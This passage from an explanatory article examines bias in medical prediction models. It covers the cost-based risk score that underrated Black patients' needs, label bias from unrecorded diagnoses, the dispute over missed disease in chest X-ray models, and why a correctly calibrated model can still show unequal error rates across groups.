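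Checking the model's cost predictions by subgroup can show whether it predicts cost accurately, but not whether cost measures need. A larger sample would only have made the reassuring result more precise. Adding more Black patients to the training data, the obvious remedy for the heart-scan software, would not have helped either, because the model would have predicted their lower spending more accurately.

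### What changing the predicted outcome did

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract calls this "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", but it is the share of selected patients who are Black, not the share of Black patients who get help. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, information unavailable to any score in advance, so 46.5% is an ideal.

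A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
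| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the cost. A hospital that runs the programme purely to save money could defend using the cost model, but the researchers argue that these programmes mainly work by preventing medical crises, which makes illness or avoidable cost the better outcome to predict.

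The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing the predicted outcome from cost to a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was nearly guaranteed, because the new outcome included the kind of illness counted in the excess.

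### Replies to the study

The company behind the score, Optum, thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. It argued that cost was one of many elements in choosing patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. In the paper's data, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors' judgement raised the share by about one percentage point. Selecting the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. These figures come from one hospital, but they are poor support for relying on doctors to correct the score.

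New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, calling the results unlawful and telling the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or stop using it (Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). A competitor, Milliman, tested two of its own models for Medicare patients in 2020 and found no indication of racial bias under its own definition. Whether that result is reassuring depends on which outcome the definition uses, as the cost breakdown shows.

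Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* argues that the remedy is too narrow because the researchers adjust the algorithm and largely ignore the structural causes of the bias. This criticism is fair, since predicting a new outcome gets more Black patients into a programme without changing why they received less care before, but it is hardly a reason to keep predicting cost.

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, are sceptical of many popular fairness criteria and argue that forcing equal error rates can harm every group. They still accept that this case is a real problem of label bias, meaning error in the reference standard that differs between groups. They think choosing the outcome carefully can sometimes prevent this bias.

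### How missing diagnoses can flatter a model

Most prediction models use a recorded diagnosis as the reference standard, and diagnoses can go unrecorded more often in one group. Suppose a hospital tests a kidney disease model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 people in each group have the disease. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 of the men with the disease but only 60 of the women.

| | Men | Women, by the records | Women, in truth |
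|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| With the disease and flagged | 80 | 48 | 50 |
| Without the disease and flagged | 180 | 182 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 81% | 80% |

By the records, the model works as well in women as in men. In truth it misses half the women with the disease. It flags 48 of the 60 diagnosed women but only two of the 40 undiagnosed ones, and those two count as false alarms. In general,

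true sensitivity = *r* × (sensitivity in recorded cases) + (1 − *r*) × (sensitivity in unrecorded cases),

where *r* is the share of cases on record. For the women that is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50%.

The example depends on the model missing the same women as the doctors. If it flagged half of the recorded cases and half of the unrecorded ones, the measured sensitivity would be 50%, which is correct. But models and doctors often miss the same women. A woman who seldom sees a doctor has no diagnosis and few test results for the model to use, so her score is low. A model trained on these records also learns to treat patients like her as healthy.

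The only hint in the breakdown is that 6% of the women have the disease on record, compared with 10% of the men. A reader could easily conclude that the women are healthier.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, a 2026 paper on software that outlines objects in pictures, shows the same effect with deliberately corrupted labels. When the researchers raised the corruption level from 50% to 75% on photographs of celebrities, the measured gap between groups shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. Photographs of faces are very different from medical scans, but the researchers needed clean labels to measure the true gap, and hospitals seldom have them.

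### How much the records miss

UK Biobank, the source of the heart scans, tested participants' blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a reason to, so its data can be used to measure how often medical records miss disease. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the blood results with the medical records of 186,449 people. The disease was missing from the records of 19% of participants with results in the diabetes range, 32% in the chronic kidney disease range and 62% in the anaemia range. Five years later, the records included the disease for 81% of the unrecorded diabetes cases, but for only 55% of the kidney cases and 31% of the anaemia cases.

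A single blood result is not enough for a diagnosis, and some doctors may reasonably have ignored a borderline value. Of 452 people with unrecorded anaemia-range values who had a second test a few years later, only 26% were still in that range. The 62% figure therefore overstates how much lasting disease the records missed.

The researchers then trained one model on recorded diagnoses and another of the same kind on blood results, and used each to choose which tenth of the undiagnosed participants to test. The model trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes-range values, 23% fewer with kidney disease and 29% fewer with anaemia than the model trained on blood results.

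For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. Among those without a diagnosis, the model trained on records selected 26% and found 32% of the cases. The model trained on blood results selected 74% and found 89%. Finding the additional cases required many more tests, because only about 3% of the non-white people selected by either model had a diabetes-range result.

Records don't always miss more disease in minority groups. Among participants with anaemia-range values, 57% of the non-white participants already had a record of anaemia, compared with 36% of the white participants. An auditor therefore has to measure the direction of label bias for each disease.

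Researchers often wait for later diagnoses instead of testing patients, but this works only if doctors eventually find most cases. It worked reasonably well for diabetes. For anaemia, Jeong and colleagues compared models trained on four different labels, and the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding low haemoglobin at enrolment.

### How a study can check its labels

Checking how the labels were produced takes little more than an afternoon with the hospital's staff. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper, recommends asking who was tested, who was referred and which groups were more likely to have missing or miscoded records. If "no diagnosis" includes people who were never tested, the label may only mean that no test was done.

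Dropping the untested patients is not a safe fix. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains why, using models that detect blocked heart arteries from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors who order further tests for a patient with a normal ECG usually have another reason for concern, such as the patient's symptoms. Among patients with normal ECGs, blocked arteries can therefore be more common in those who were tested than in those who were not.

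Checking the cost score against a second outcome exposed its flaw. This check needs no new contact with patients, so the expense is mostly in obtaining and linking data, here insurance claims and medical records. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) presents this as a statistical test of whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it should not predict. But the second outcome may share the first one's faults. Chronic conditions are counted from diagnoses, and patients with poor access to care will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs. If that was true of the Black patients in the 2019 study, the real gap in illness was larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8 chronic conditions.

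**Expert re-reading** suits images and written notes. Specialists review a random sample without knowing the patient's group or the model's output. The sample must include patients recorded as healthy, because missed disease is among them, and this makes the check slow. In the kidney example, 940 women have no diagnosis and 40 of them are ill. A random quarter of them, 235 women, would contain about ten hidden cases. At five minutes each, reviewing all 235 would take a specialist nearly 20 hours, and the estimate of hidden cases among the 940 would still range from about 22 to 72. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) offers a way to get more from such a sample by combining a few checked records with many unchecked ones. Experts also can't find disease that the image or note doesn't show, which matters for the disputed labels in chest X-ray datasets.

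Laboratory confirmation is the strongest check for diseases that a test can define. It requires funding, consent and follow-up of abnormal results, and few researchers could justify biopsies on people who seem healthy. Testing a random sample costs less. When Jeong and colleagues assumed that only a random tenth of their training participants had blood results, training directly on those results did at least as well as statistically correcting the recorded diagnoses. Laboratory results can also have label bias. HbA1c, the usual blood test for diabetes, may run higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so some of the extra diabetes cases in non-white participants may not be real.

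Where testing is impossible, researchers can try to estimate what it would have found. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) do this in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* using how advanced a disease is at diagnosis, since groups that doctors test less often tend to be diagnosed later. In British records, the odds of getting a urine test for kidney disease were about ten times as high for patients with diabetes as for those without it. The researchers estimated how many patients without diabetes would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them equally often. By that estimate, there were 1.55 cases for each one an ordinary model predicted, compared with 1.01 for their corrected model.

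The correction is easy to apply, but it succeeds partly by definition, because the method itself supplies the missing cases. In simulations, where the researchers knew the true cases, it cut the same ratio from 1.34 to 1.02 in the group with too few diagnoses. The method assumes that the disease never regresses and that doctors find advanced cases equally well in every group. If doctors diagnose one group late even when its patients are severely ill, the method will underestimate how many of that group's cases are missing.

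## Missed disease in chest X-ray models and the dispute over its cause

Researchers agree that chest X-ray models have missed disease more often in some groups, but they disagree about why. The breakdown of results by group that started the dispute appeared in *Nature Medicine* in December 2021.

### What the 2021 study measured

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained a standard neural network on each of three public collections of chest X-rays, and then on all three combined.

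| Dataset | Source | Images | Patients | Sex with most missed disease | Age group with most missed disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | A Boston hospital | 371,858 | 65,079 | Women | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 223,648 | 64,740 | Women | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH's research hospital | 112,120 | 30,805 | Men | Over 80 |
| All three | | 707,626 | 160,624 | Women | 0–20 |

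(The paper gives 129,819 patients for the combined data, but that is the sum of the first two rows only.)

The labels came from software that extracts findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, from radiologists' written reports. An image with no positive finding got the label "no finding". The researchers counted uncertain findings as negative, so an X-ray whose report mentioned only possible pneumonia also got that label. They trained the network to predict every label, including "no finding", from the images alone, without the patients' age, sex or race. Its AUC, averaged over the labels, was between 0.81 and 0.86.

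Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define underdiagnosis as labelling a sick patient "no finding". The underdiagnosis rate is the share of images with disease that the model labels this way, so it equals 100% minus the model's sensitivity to disease of any kind. They chose this error because hospitals might use such a model to sort a queue, where a patient wrongly labelled healthy would go to the back, while a patient with the wrong diagnosis would still see a doctor. They used the same threshold for all patients, the one with the highest F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

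In MIMIC-CXR, the only dataset that recorded race and insurance, the model missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The miss rate was often higher still in intersectional groups. It was higher in Hispanic women than in white women, and highest in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest intersectional groups did not consistently have the highest rates, so small numbers in the training data do not fully explain the gaps.

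Unlike the other datasets, ChestX-ray14 showed more missed disease in men and in patients over 80. The researchers suggest this may be because few of its patients were over 80, different software produced its labels, and the research hospital admits only people with an illness that its scientists are studying. In MIMIC-CXR, the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, according to the paper, so the racial comparison leaves out about 100,000 X-rays of people seen in the emergency department. It therefore describes the sickest patients, and the rates could differ among people who went home the same day.

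### Opposite errors

The strongest clue to the cause is that the model raised fewer false alarms in the groups where it missed more disease. A false alarm here is a healthy patient whom the model did not label "no finding".

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of network on the same Boston images and reported the rates for each racial group.

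| MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| False alarms | 25% | 26% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The model's AUC is the same for Black and white patients, but it misses disease six points more often in Black patients and raises false alarms five points less often. This is what happens when a model calls patients healthy too readily in one group. Lowering the score an image needs for "no finding" puts more images of both sick and healthy patients in that category, so missed disease rises and false alarms fall. If the model were simply worse at reading Black patients' X-rays, it would make more errors of both kinds in that group, and its AUC would be lower.

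Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take it as evidence of bias that the two rates moved in opposite directions. They argue that random errors would have raised both, so the pattern is "consistent only with selective algorithmic underdiagnosis". Their critics accept the pattern but think harmless differences between the groups could also produce it.

### What the critics proposed instead

The main reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), starts from differences in age and prevalence. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, the label "no finding" applied to 7% of white patients, 9% of Asian patients and 9% of Black patients. Among women under 40, the figures were 15%, 14% and 21%. A model trained on such data learns that younger patients are more often healthy and gives them higher scores for "no finding". That is reasonable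 for estimating a probability, but with a single threshold, more of the young patients who are sick are classified as healthy.

A higher proportion of healthy people in a group can raise its underdiagnosis rate only through the model's scores, as in this example, or through the kind of disease its sick members have, because the rate is calculated only among sick people. Young patients, for instance, may have milder disease that is harder to see. A second published critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), also attributes the difficulty to other differences between the groups.

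Bernhardt and colleagues also question the labels. When radiologists checked the software that labelled CheXpert, its F1 score for "no finding" was 0.76. If its sensitivity and positive predictive value were equal, about one in four images it called "no finding" had a finding. Nobody had tested whether the software made more mistakes for some groups of patients.

Their most awkward objection concerns disease missing from the records, the label bias described in the previous section. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each dataset at random into training and test images, so the test labels had the same faults as the training labels. Suppose 500 of 1,000 Black patients have disease, and radiologists overlooked it in 100 of those 500. The study's method would score two models as follows.

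| | A model that finds all the disease | A model that repeats the radiologists' misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed disease, by the labels | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms, by the labels | 17% | 0% |
| Missed disease, in truth | 0% | 20% |

Scoring the models against the labels makes the perfect model appear to overdiagnose Black patients and the biased model appear to make no errors. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such a test cannot show whether a model is fair.

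As the example shows, faulty test labels would make a fair model appear to raise more false alarms in Black patients. The real models raised fewer, so faulty test labels can't explain that result. Faulty training labels could. If radiologists overlooked disease in Black patients, these patients' images would be labeled "no finding" too often, and a model that could tell which patients were Black would learn to apply the label to them more readily. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of images from Black patients carry the label, compared with 29% from white patients. But the Black patients were also about five years younger on average, so they may really have been healthier. Either cause would lead the model to miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in Black patients.

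### The original authors' answer

The 2021 paper by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already addressed several of these points. It acknowledges that setting a different threshold for each group could easily equalise missed disease, but it lists problems with doing so. Large differences in false alarms could remain. This objection is weak for the Black and white patients in the Boston results, because lowering Black patients' missed disease to 19% would raise their false alarms from 20% to roughly the 25% seen in white patients. The hospital would also have to know each patient's group, and it would need many more thresholds. The study's categories of sex, age, race and insurance make 180 combinations (2 × 5 × 6 × 3), many with too few patients to set a threshold reliably.

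They argue that missed disease is still harmful even if differences in prevalence explain it. If the model misses more disease in Black patients because fewer of them are sick, those who are sick still wait longer for care.

They agree that the labels are a problem and ask for careful audits of labelling software, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it. Doctors are known to underdiagnose some of these groups, for example Black patients with chronic lung disease, so a model trained on doctors' reports may copy that error and add to it. This is plausible, but the study had no independent diagnoses to measure how much disease the doctors had missed.

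### Matching the patients

Glocker and colleagues, a team that included all three critics, tested how much of the gap came from the mix of patients. They randomly resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size, with similar ages and the same disease prevalence, and then evaluated the same models again.

| "No finding" | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, missed disease before matching | 19% | 17% | 25% |
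| MIMIC-CXR, missed disease after matching | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| CheXpert, missed disease before matching | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, missed disease after matching | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Most of the racial gap disappeared, and age is probably the main explanation. A new overall threshold cannot be the reason, because it would have moved every group's rate in the same direction, and in MIMIC-CXR the rate rose for white patients and fell for Black patients. Matching prevalence cannot be the reason either, because it does not change a rate calculated only among patients with disease.

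That moves the question from race to age but doesn't settle it, because a sick 25-year-old is still more likely than an older patient to be told the scan is clear. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate of missed disease was 21% for women and 19% for men both before and after matching, though the matching was by race and not designed to remove a gap between the sexes.

Matching did not help for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In MIMIC-CXR, the model missed 20% of cases in Black patients and 15% in white patients, and it raised fewer false alarms in Black patients (16% against 22%). In CheXpert, the matched AUC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients, so the model was slightly worse at ranking Black patients, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

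The researchers also tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's images. On the Boston images, the Stanford model missed disease in 25% of Black and 19% of white patients, the same rates as the Boston model. Glocker and colleagues infer that the gap comes more from the test images than from the training. The result is consistent with that inference, but the same software labelled both datasets, and both came from American teaching hospitals. If radiologists at the two hospitals overlook the same disease, two models trained separately would share the bias.

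### Whether a model can see race, and whether it uses it

A model can treat Black patients differently only if it can recognise them from an X-ray. Radiologists cannot do this reliably, but *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) showed that software can. Networks trained to identify Black patients from chest X-rays reached AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from hospitals not included in the training data. The preprint was published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, with Judy Gichoya as first author.

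The obvious explanations did not account for how well the models predicted race from the images. Body mass index predicted race barely better than chance (AUC 0.52 to 0.55), and disease labels did little better (0.57 to 0.61). The models still predicted race with an AUC of 0.94 or above after bone density information was removed from the images.

Banerjee and colleagues then froze a network trained only to find disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal features, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. They concluded that disease models may learn race without anyone intending them to, and that a radiologist checking the output could not tell if a model used race.

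Glocker and colleagues showed the limits of this test by running it on a network trained on ordinary photographs and no X-rays. The network's features predicted race in CheXpert with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, about the same as the 0.78 to 0.80 from a disease model's features. X-rays contain information about race, so almost any features will retain some of it, whether or not the final layer uses it to predict disease. In the researchers' disease models, race did not align with the main direction that separated sick from healthy patients. Some statistical tests still found associations, notably between Black patients and the score for pleural effusion, the finding whose gap had remained after matching.

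*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a more direct approach. The researcher trains many versions of a model that encode an attribute to different degrees, then checks whether the gap between groups changes with how strongly the model encodes the attribute.

### Repairs that did not travel

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach on a large scale, training 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR across four labels, four attributes and six training methods. Models that encoded age more strongly had larger age gaps in missed disease for "no finding" (a correlation of 0.82). For pleural effusion and race, the correlation was 0.71. These results are better evidence than the frozen-network test that models use demographic information, although something else that varied between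 the models could have affected both how strongly they encoded demographics and how large the gaps were.

Several of the training methods aim to reduce such gaps, either by giving more weight to groups the model does badly on or by penalising it for encoding the demographic attribute. They worked at the original hospital. An ordinary model for an enlarged heart had rates of missed disease that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and some models trained with these methods closed this gap with a similar AUC. But calibration was often worse. Among models for "no finding", those with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration between the groups.

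The researchers then tested the models on five datasets from elsewhere. Models that ranked well on AUC in Boston also ranked well on the new data, but fairness rankings carried over much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps in the new data, and in three more the relationship was weak. A hospital that bought the model with the smallest gap in the supplier's figures would therefore have gained little or no fairness in about half of the combinations.

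A model trained on CheXpert to recognise "no finding" missed disease about equally often in women and men in that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR images, which came from a different hospital, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points in women and 0.8 in men, opening a gap of about three points.

Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller gaps at the new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. This is useful for a developer who has no data from the hospitals that will use the model. A hospital with its own labelled images can measure the gap directly.

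### Newer models that read images and text

These studies examined networks trained on labels. Many newer models are trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, and users can ask them about a finding in words. This training doesn't need labelling software, but findings that the radiologists left out of their reports are still missing from the training text.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one such model, CheXzero. On MIMIC-CXR it again missed disease more often in women, younger adults and Black patients, and its miss rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. A conventional network with a similar AUC had larger gaps on these images, but generally smaller ones on data from other hospitals.

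The study also used images that doctors had labelled directly, which removes the labelling software as an explanation. On 666 such images from CheXpert, the gaps between groups were larger for the model than for three radiologists. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for this difference, which is not believable from 666 images. The test very probably treated repeated resamples of the same images as new patients. If the 666 resemble the full dataset, only about 17 of them show Black women, so the comparison of Black women with white men is weak evidence whatever the p-value.

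On 39,053 doctor-labelled images from a Spanish hospital, the age gap exceeded 20 points for 45 of 48 findings, and the sex gap exceeded five points for 31. The age gaps are hard to dismiss, but some of the sex gaps are probably due to chance, because the rarest findings had barely 100 images. The largest sex gap, 24 points for multiple nodules, comes from 102 images, and its published interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points is far too narrow for so few. If half the images were of women, the interval should extend at least 12 points either side of the estimate.

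*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including CheXzero, on ten findings in MIMIC-CXR. The AUC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average. Threshold choice does not affect AUC, so it does not fully explain the disparities in these models. Some of the difference will be due to chance, because some racial groups were small and three of the findings were present in over 90% of the images, which makes a group's AUC unstable.

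In six of the models, the researchers subtracted the part of the internal features that predicted race and retrained the final layer. The AUC for disease fell by only 0.0015. Subtracting the part that predicted heart failure lowered the AUC by 0.018, about 12 times as much. Kim and colleagues conclude that the racial gap follows how common each finding is in each group, not the model's use of race.

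This does not necessarily contradict the 2024 study of 3,456 models, because the two measured different things. Kim and colleagues removed only the simplest traces of race, and a more flexible network could still recover race from what was left (AUC 0.91). An AUC can also fail to show a shift in one group's scores, as it did for the invented pneumonia model.

Other recent papers report much smaller gaps, on measures that are poorly suited to finding missed disease:

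- *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) gives accuracies between 84.9% and 86.1% across three racial groups for a model called BiasCareVL. Across age groups its accuracy varied by 5.7 points, against 11.8 to 14.4 for three unaided human experts. Accuracy, as usually defined, also counts every correct "absent", so for a rare disease it can stay high in a group where the model misses most cases.
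- *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) scores a model that writes whole reports, with a higher score for reports closer to the radiologist's. White patients averaged 1.06 and non-white patients 0.96. Among women the scores were 1.13 and 0.92. None of the differences was statistically significant, which the paper takes as evidence of "equitable performance". Without confidence intervals, it is equally possible that the test set was too small to confirm a real gap among women.

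*FairLLaVA* (2026) includes reports in which an earlier model, LLaVA-Rad, mentioned an important finding for a patient in one group and omitted the same finding for a patient in another. An average score can conceal such differences. The reports are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The 2021 breakdown showed that, at the threshold used, the models were more likely to label sick patients as healthy in some groups than in others. Its critics confirmed the racial gap in their own analysis. The breakdown could not establish the cause, because an ill-suited threshold, a younger group of patients and doctors who overlook disease can all produce the same pair of error rates. Further checks would give different results for each of these causes.

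| Possible cause | Check | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold does not suit every group | Compare AUC and calibration by group, then both error rates at several thresholds | The model's scores, not only its yes-or-no answers |
| The groups have different patients | Match by age, type and severity of disease, and hospital department | Those details for every patient |
| The labelling software makes more errors in one group | Have radiologists re-read a random sample from each group | Expert time |
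| Radiologists overlook disease in one group | Compare the X-ray labels with a CT scan or a later diagnosis | Follow-up that does not depend on the first reading |
| The model uses race, sex or age as a shortcut | Train versions that encode the attribute more or less strongly | Access to training |

Researchers have done the most work on the second and fifth rows, and the matching has become stricter. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds a test of 6,048 ChestX-ray14 images, with exactly 72 for every combination of sex, age band, finding and presence or absence of that finding. Prevalence is therefore identical in every group and cannot distort overall accuracy. The test had to leave out pneumonia because the dataset held only five positive images of men aged 80 or over. It still uses the dataset's own labels, so matching does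 not correct for disease that the reports missed.

The first row takes the least work, since a team that has run a model already has its scores. Yet *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of newer chest X-ray models, still uses the gap in underdiagnosis at one fixed threshold per label as its main measure. The fourth row takes the most work, and it is the only one that bears on the original accusation. Existing CT scans are not enough, because doctors order them selectively, as they do the tests for blocked heart arteries. A fair check would need CT scans or long follow-up for a random sample of patients in each group whose X-rays were reported as normal.

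## Why an accurate model can still perform unequally across groups

The critics of the chest X-ray study argued that harmless differences between groups can produce unequal error rates. This can happen even when every risk a model predicts is correct.

### Two groups and one correct model

Suppose a model assigns each patient in two groups of 1,000 a 5%, 20% or 60% risk of having a disease, and these risks are exactly right. In both groups, 20 of every 100 patients at 20% risk have the disease. The groups differ only in how many patients are at each risk level. The hospital flags patients whose risk is above 50%.

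| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% risk | 700, of whom 35 have the disease | 500, of whom 25 have it |
| Patients at 20% risk | 200, of whom 40 have it | 200, of whom 40 have it |
| Patients at 60% risk (flagged) | 100, of whom 60 have it | 300, of whom 180 have it |
| Prevalence | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| Sensitivity | 44% (60 of 135) | 73% (180 of 245) |
| False-positive rate | 5% (40 of 865) | 16% (120 of 755) |
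| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags, or 100% minus the specificity.

A breakdown by group would show sensitivity 29 percentage points lower in group A, even though the model gives everyone the right risk and the hospital applies the same threshold to everyone. Sensitivity is lower because group A has 900 people at 5% or 20% risk, which is below the threshold. Each of them is unlikely to be ill, but together they account for 75 of the group's 135 cases.

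For any model whose risks are right, the expected sensitivity is

sensitivity = (sum of the risks of flagged patients) / (sum of the risks of all patients).

A group's sensitivity depends on how risk is spread within the group, so two groups with different spreads will usually have different sensitivities. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this problem infra-marginality, a term from economics. Whether a hospital holds everyone to the same standard depends on what happens to patients at the margin, meaning those close to the threshold, but error rates average over everyone, including patients far from it.

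The positive predictive values are equal partly because only one risk level lies above the threshold. If 100 of group B's 300 high-risk patients had a risk of 90% instead of 60%, group B's positive predictive value would be 70%.

### Which measures should match

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out when to expect performance gaps between groups. They consider an ideal model, which gives each patient the true probability of the outcome given the information it has. They assume that the reference standard is correct and that the data represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. They then ask whether the ideal model has two properties.

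Sufficiency means that among patients with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group. A score of 20% then corresponds to the same risk in every group, so the groups' calibration curves coincide. Separation means that among patients with the same true status, the scores have the same distribution in every group. The groups then have the same sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, and the same AUC. The model in the example satisfies sufficiency but not separation.

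Which property to expect depends on how the groups differ, and Pfohl and colleagues study four basic ways. In two of them, the patients' characteristics help to cause the outcome, as smoking helps to cause heart attacks:

- The groups differ in their characteristics ("covariate shift"). One group smokes more, but a smoker in either group has the same risk.
- The groups differ in how the outcome arises ("outcome shift"). They smoke equally, but something the records omit, such as fumes at work, raises the risk in one of them.

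In the other two, the disease causes what the model sees, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray:

- The groups differ in disease frequency ("label shift"). Pneumonia is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
- The groups differ in how the disease shows ("presentation shift"). Pneumonia is equally common in both, but the shadow is fainter in one.

The table lists the properties an ideal model is certain to have, which depend on whether the patient's group is one of its inputs.

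| How the groups differ | Sufficiency, without group as input | Sufficiency, with group as input | Separation, without group as input | Separation, with group as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How the outcome arises | No | Yes | No | No |
| Disease frequency | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the disease shows | No | Yes | No | No |

"No" means only that the property is not guaranteed to hold. When groups differ in several of these ways at once, the answers are the same as in the second and fourth rows.

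Readers can expect an ideal model that uses the patient's group to be equally well calibrated across groups, but generally not to have equal sensitivity, specificity or AUC, because separation is certain in only one of the eight cases.

In Pfohl and colleagues' simulation of the disease-frequency case, half of one group and a tenth of the other have the disease. In both groups, the model sees a single measurement, which averages 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers determine how an ideal model performs at a threshold of 50%.

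| | Group with 50% prevalence | Group with 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Without group as input: sensitivity | 72% | 72% |
| Without group as input: specificity | 92% | 92% |
| Without group as input: positive predictive value | 90% | 51% |
| With group as input: sensitivity | 84% | 46% |
| With group as input: specificity | 84% | 98% |
| With group as input: positive predictive value | 84% | 74% |

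The model that doesn't use group membership catches the same share of cases in both groups, but its flags are nearly always correct in one group and correct only slightly more than half the time in the other. Adding group membership corrects the probabilities and raises accuracy in both groups (from 82% to 84% in the first and from 90% to 93% in the second). It also creates a 38-point gap in sensitivity between the groups, and the model then misses more than half of the cases in the second group. A team that compared only accuracy would therefore choose a different model from a team that compared only the sensitivity gap.

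Leaving group out of a model's inputs does not guarantee equal sensitivity either. If software can infer a patient's group from the other inputs, as it can infer race from chest X-rays, the ideal model behaves much as if group were an input.

### Checking whether the mix of patients explains a gap

Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the ordinary breakdown with a weighted evaluation, which estimates how the model would do on the whole dataset if its patients were distributed like those in one group. For group A, the steps are:

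1. Choose a control, which is whatever might explain the gap. It can be the patients' characteristics, their true outcomes or their scores.
2. For each patient in the whole dataset, estimate the probability that someone with that value of the control belongs to group A.
3. Use that probability as the patient's weight, which gives the weighted dataset the same spread of the control as group A.
4. Calculate sensitivity, or any other measure, on the weighted dataset.
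5. Subtract the result from group A's own figure. If the remainder is close to zero, the control accounts for the gap.

In the two-group example, sensitivity is 63% for all 2,000 patients (240 of 380 cases), 19 points higher than in group A. Controlling for the score means weighting all the patients to match group A's score distribution. Group A supplies 700 of the 1,200 patients who score 5%, so each of those 1,200 gets a weight of 0.58. The weights are 0.5 at a score of 20% and 0.25 at 60%. The weighted dataset then has the equivalent of 700, 200 and 100 patients at the three scores. Its sensitivity is 44%, the same as group A's, so none of the 19-point difference remains.

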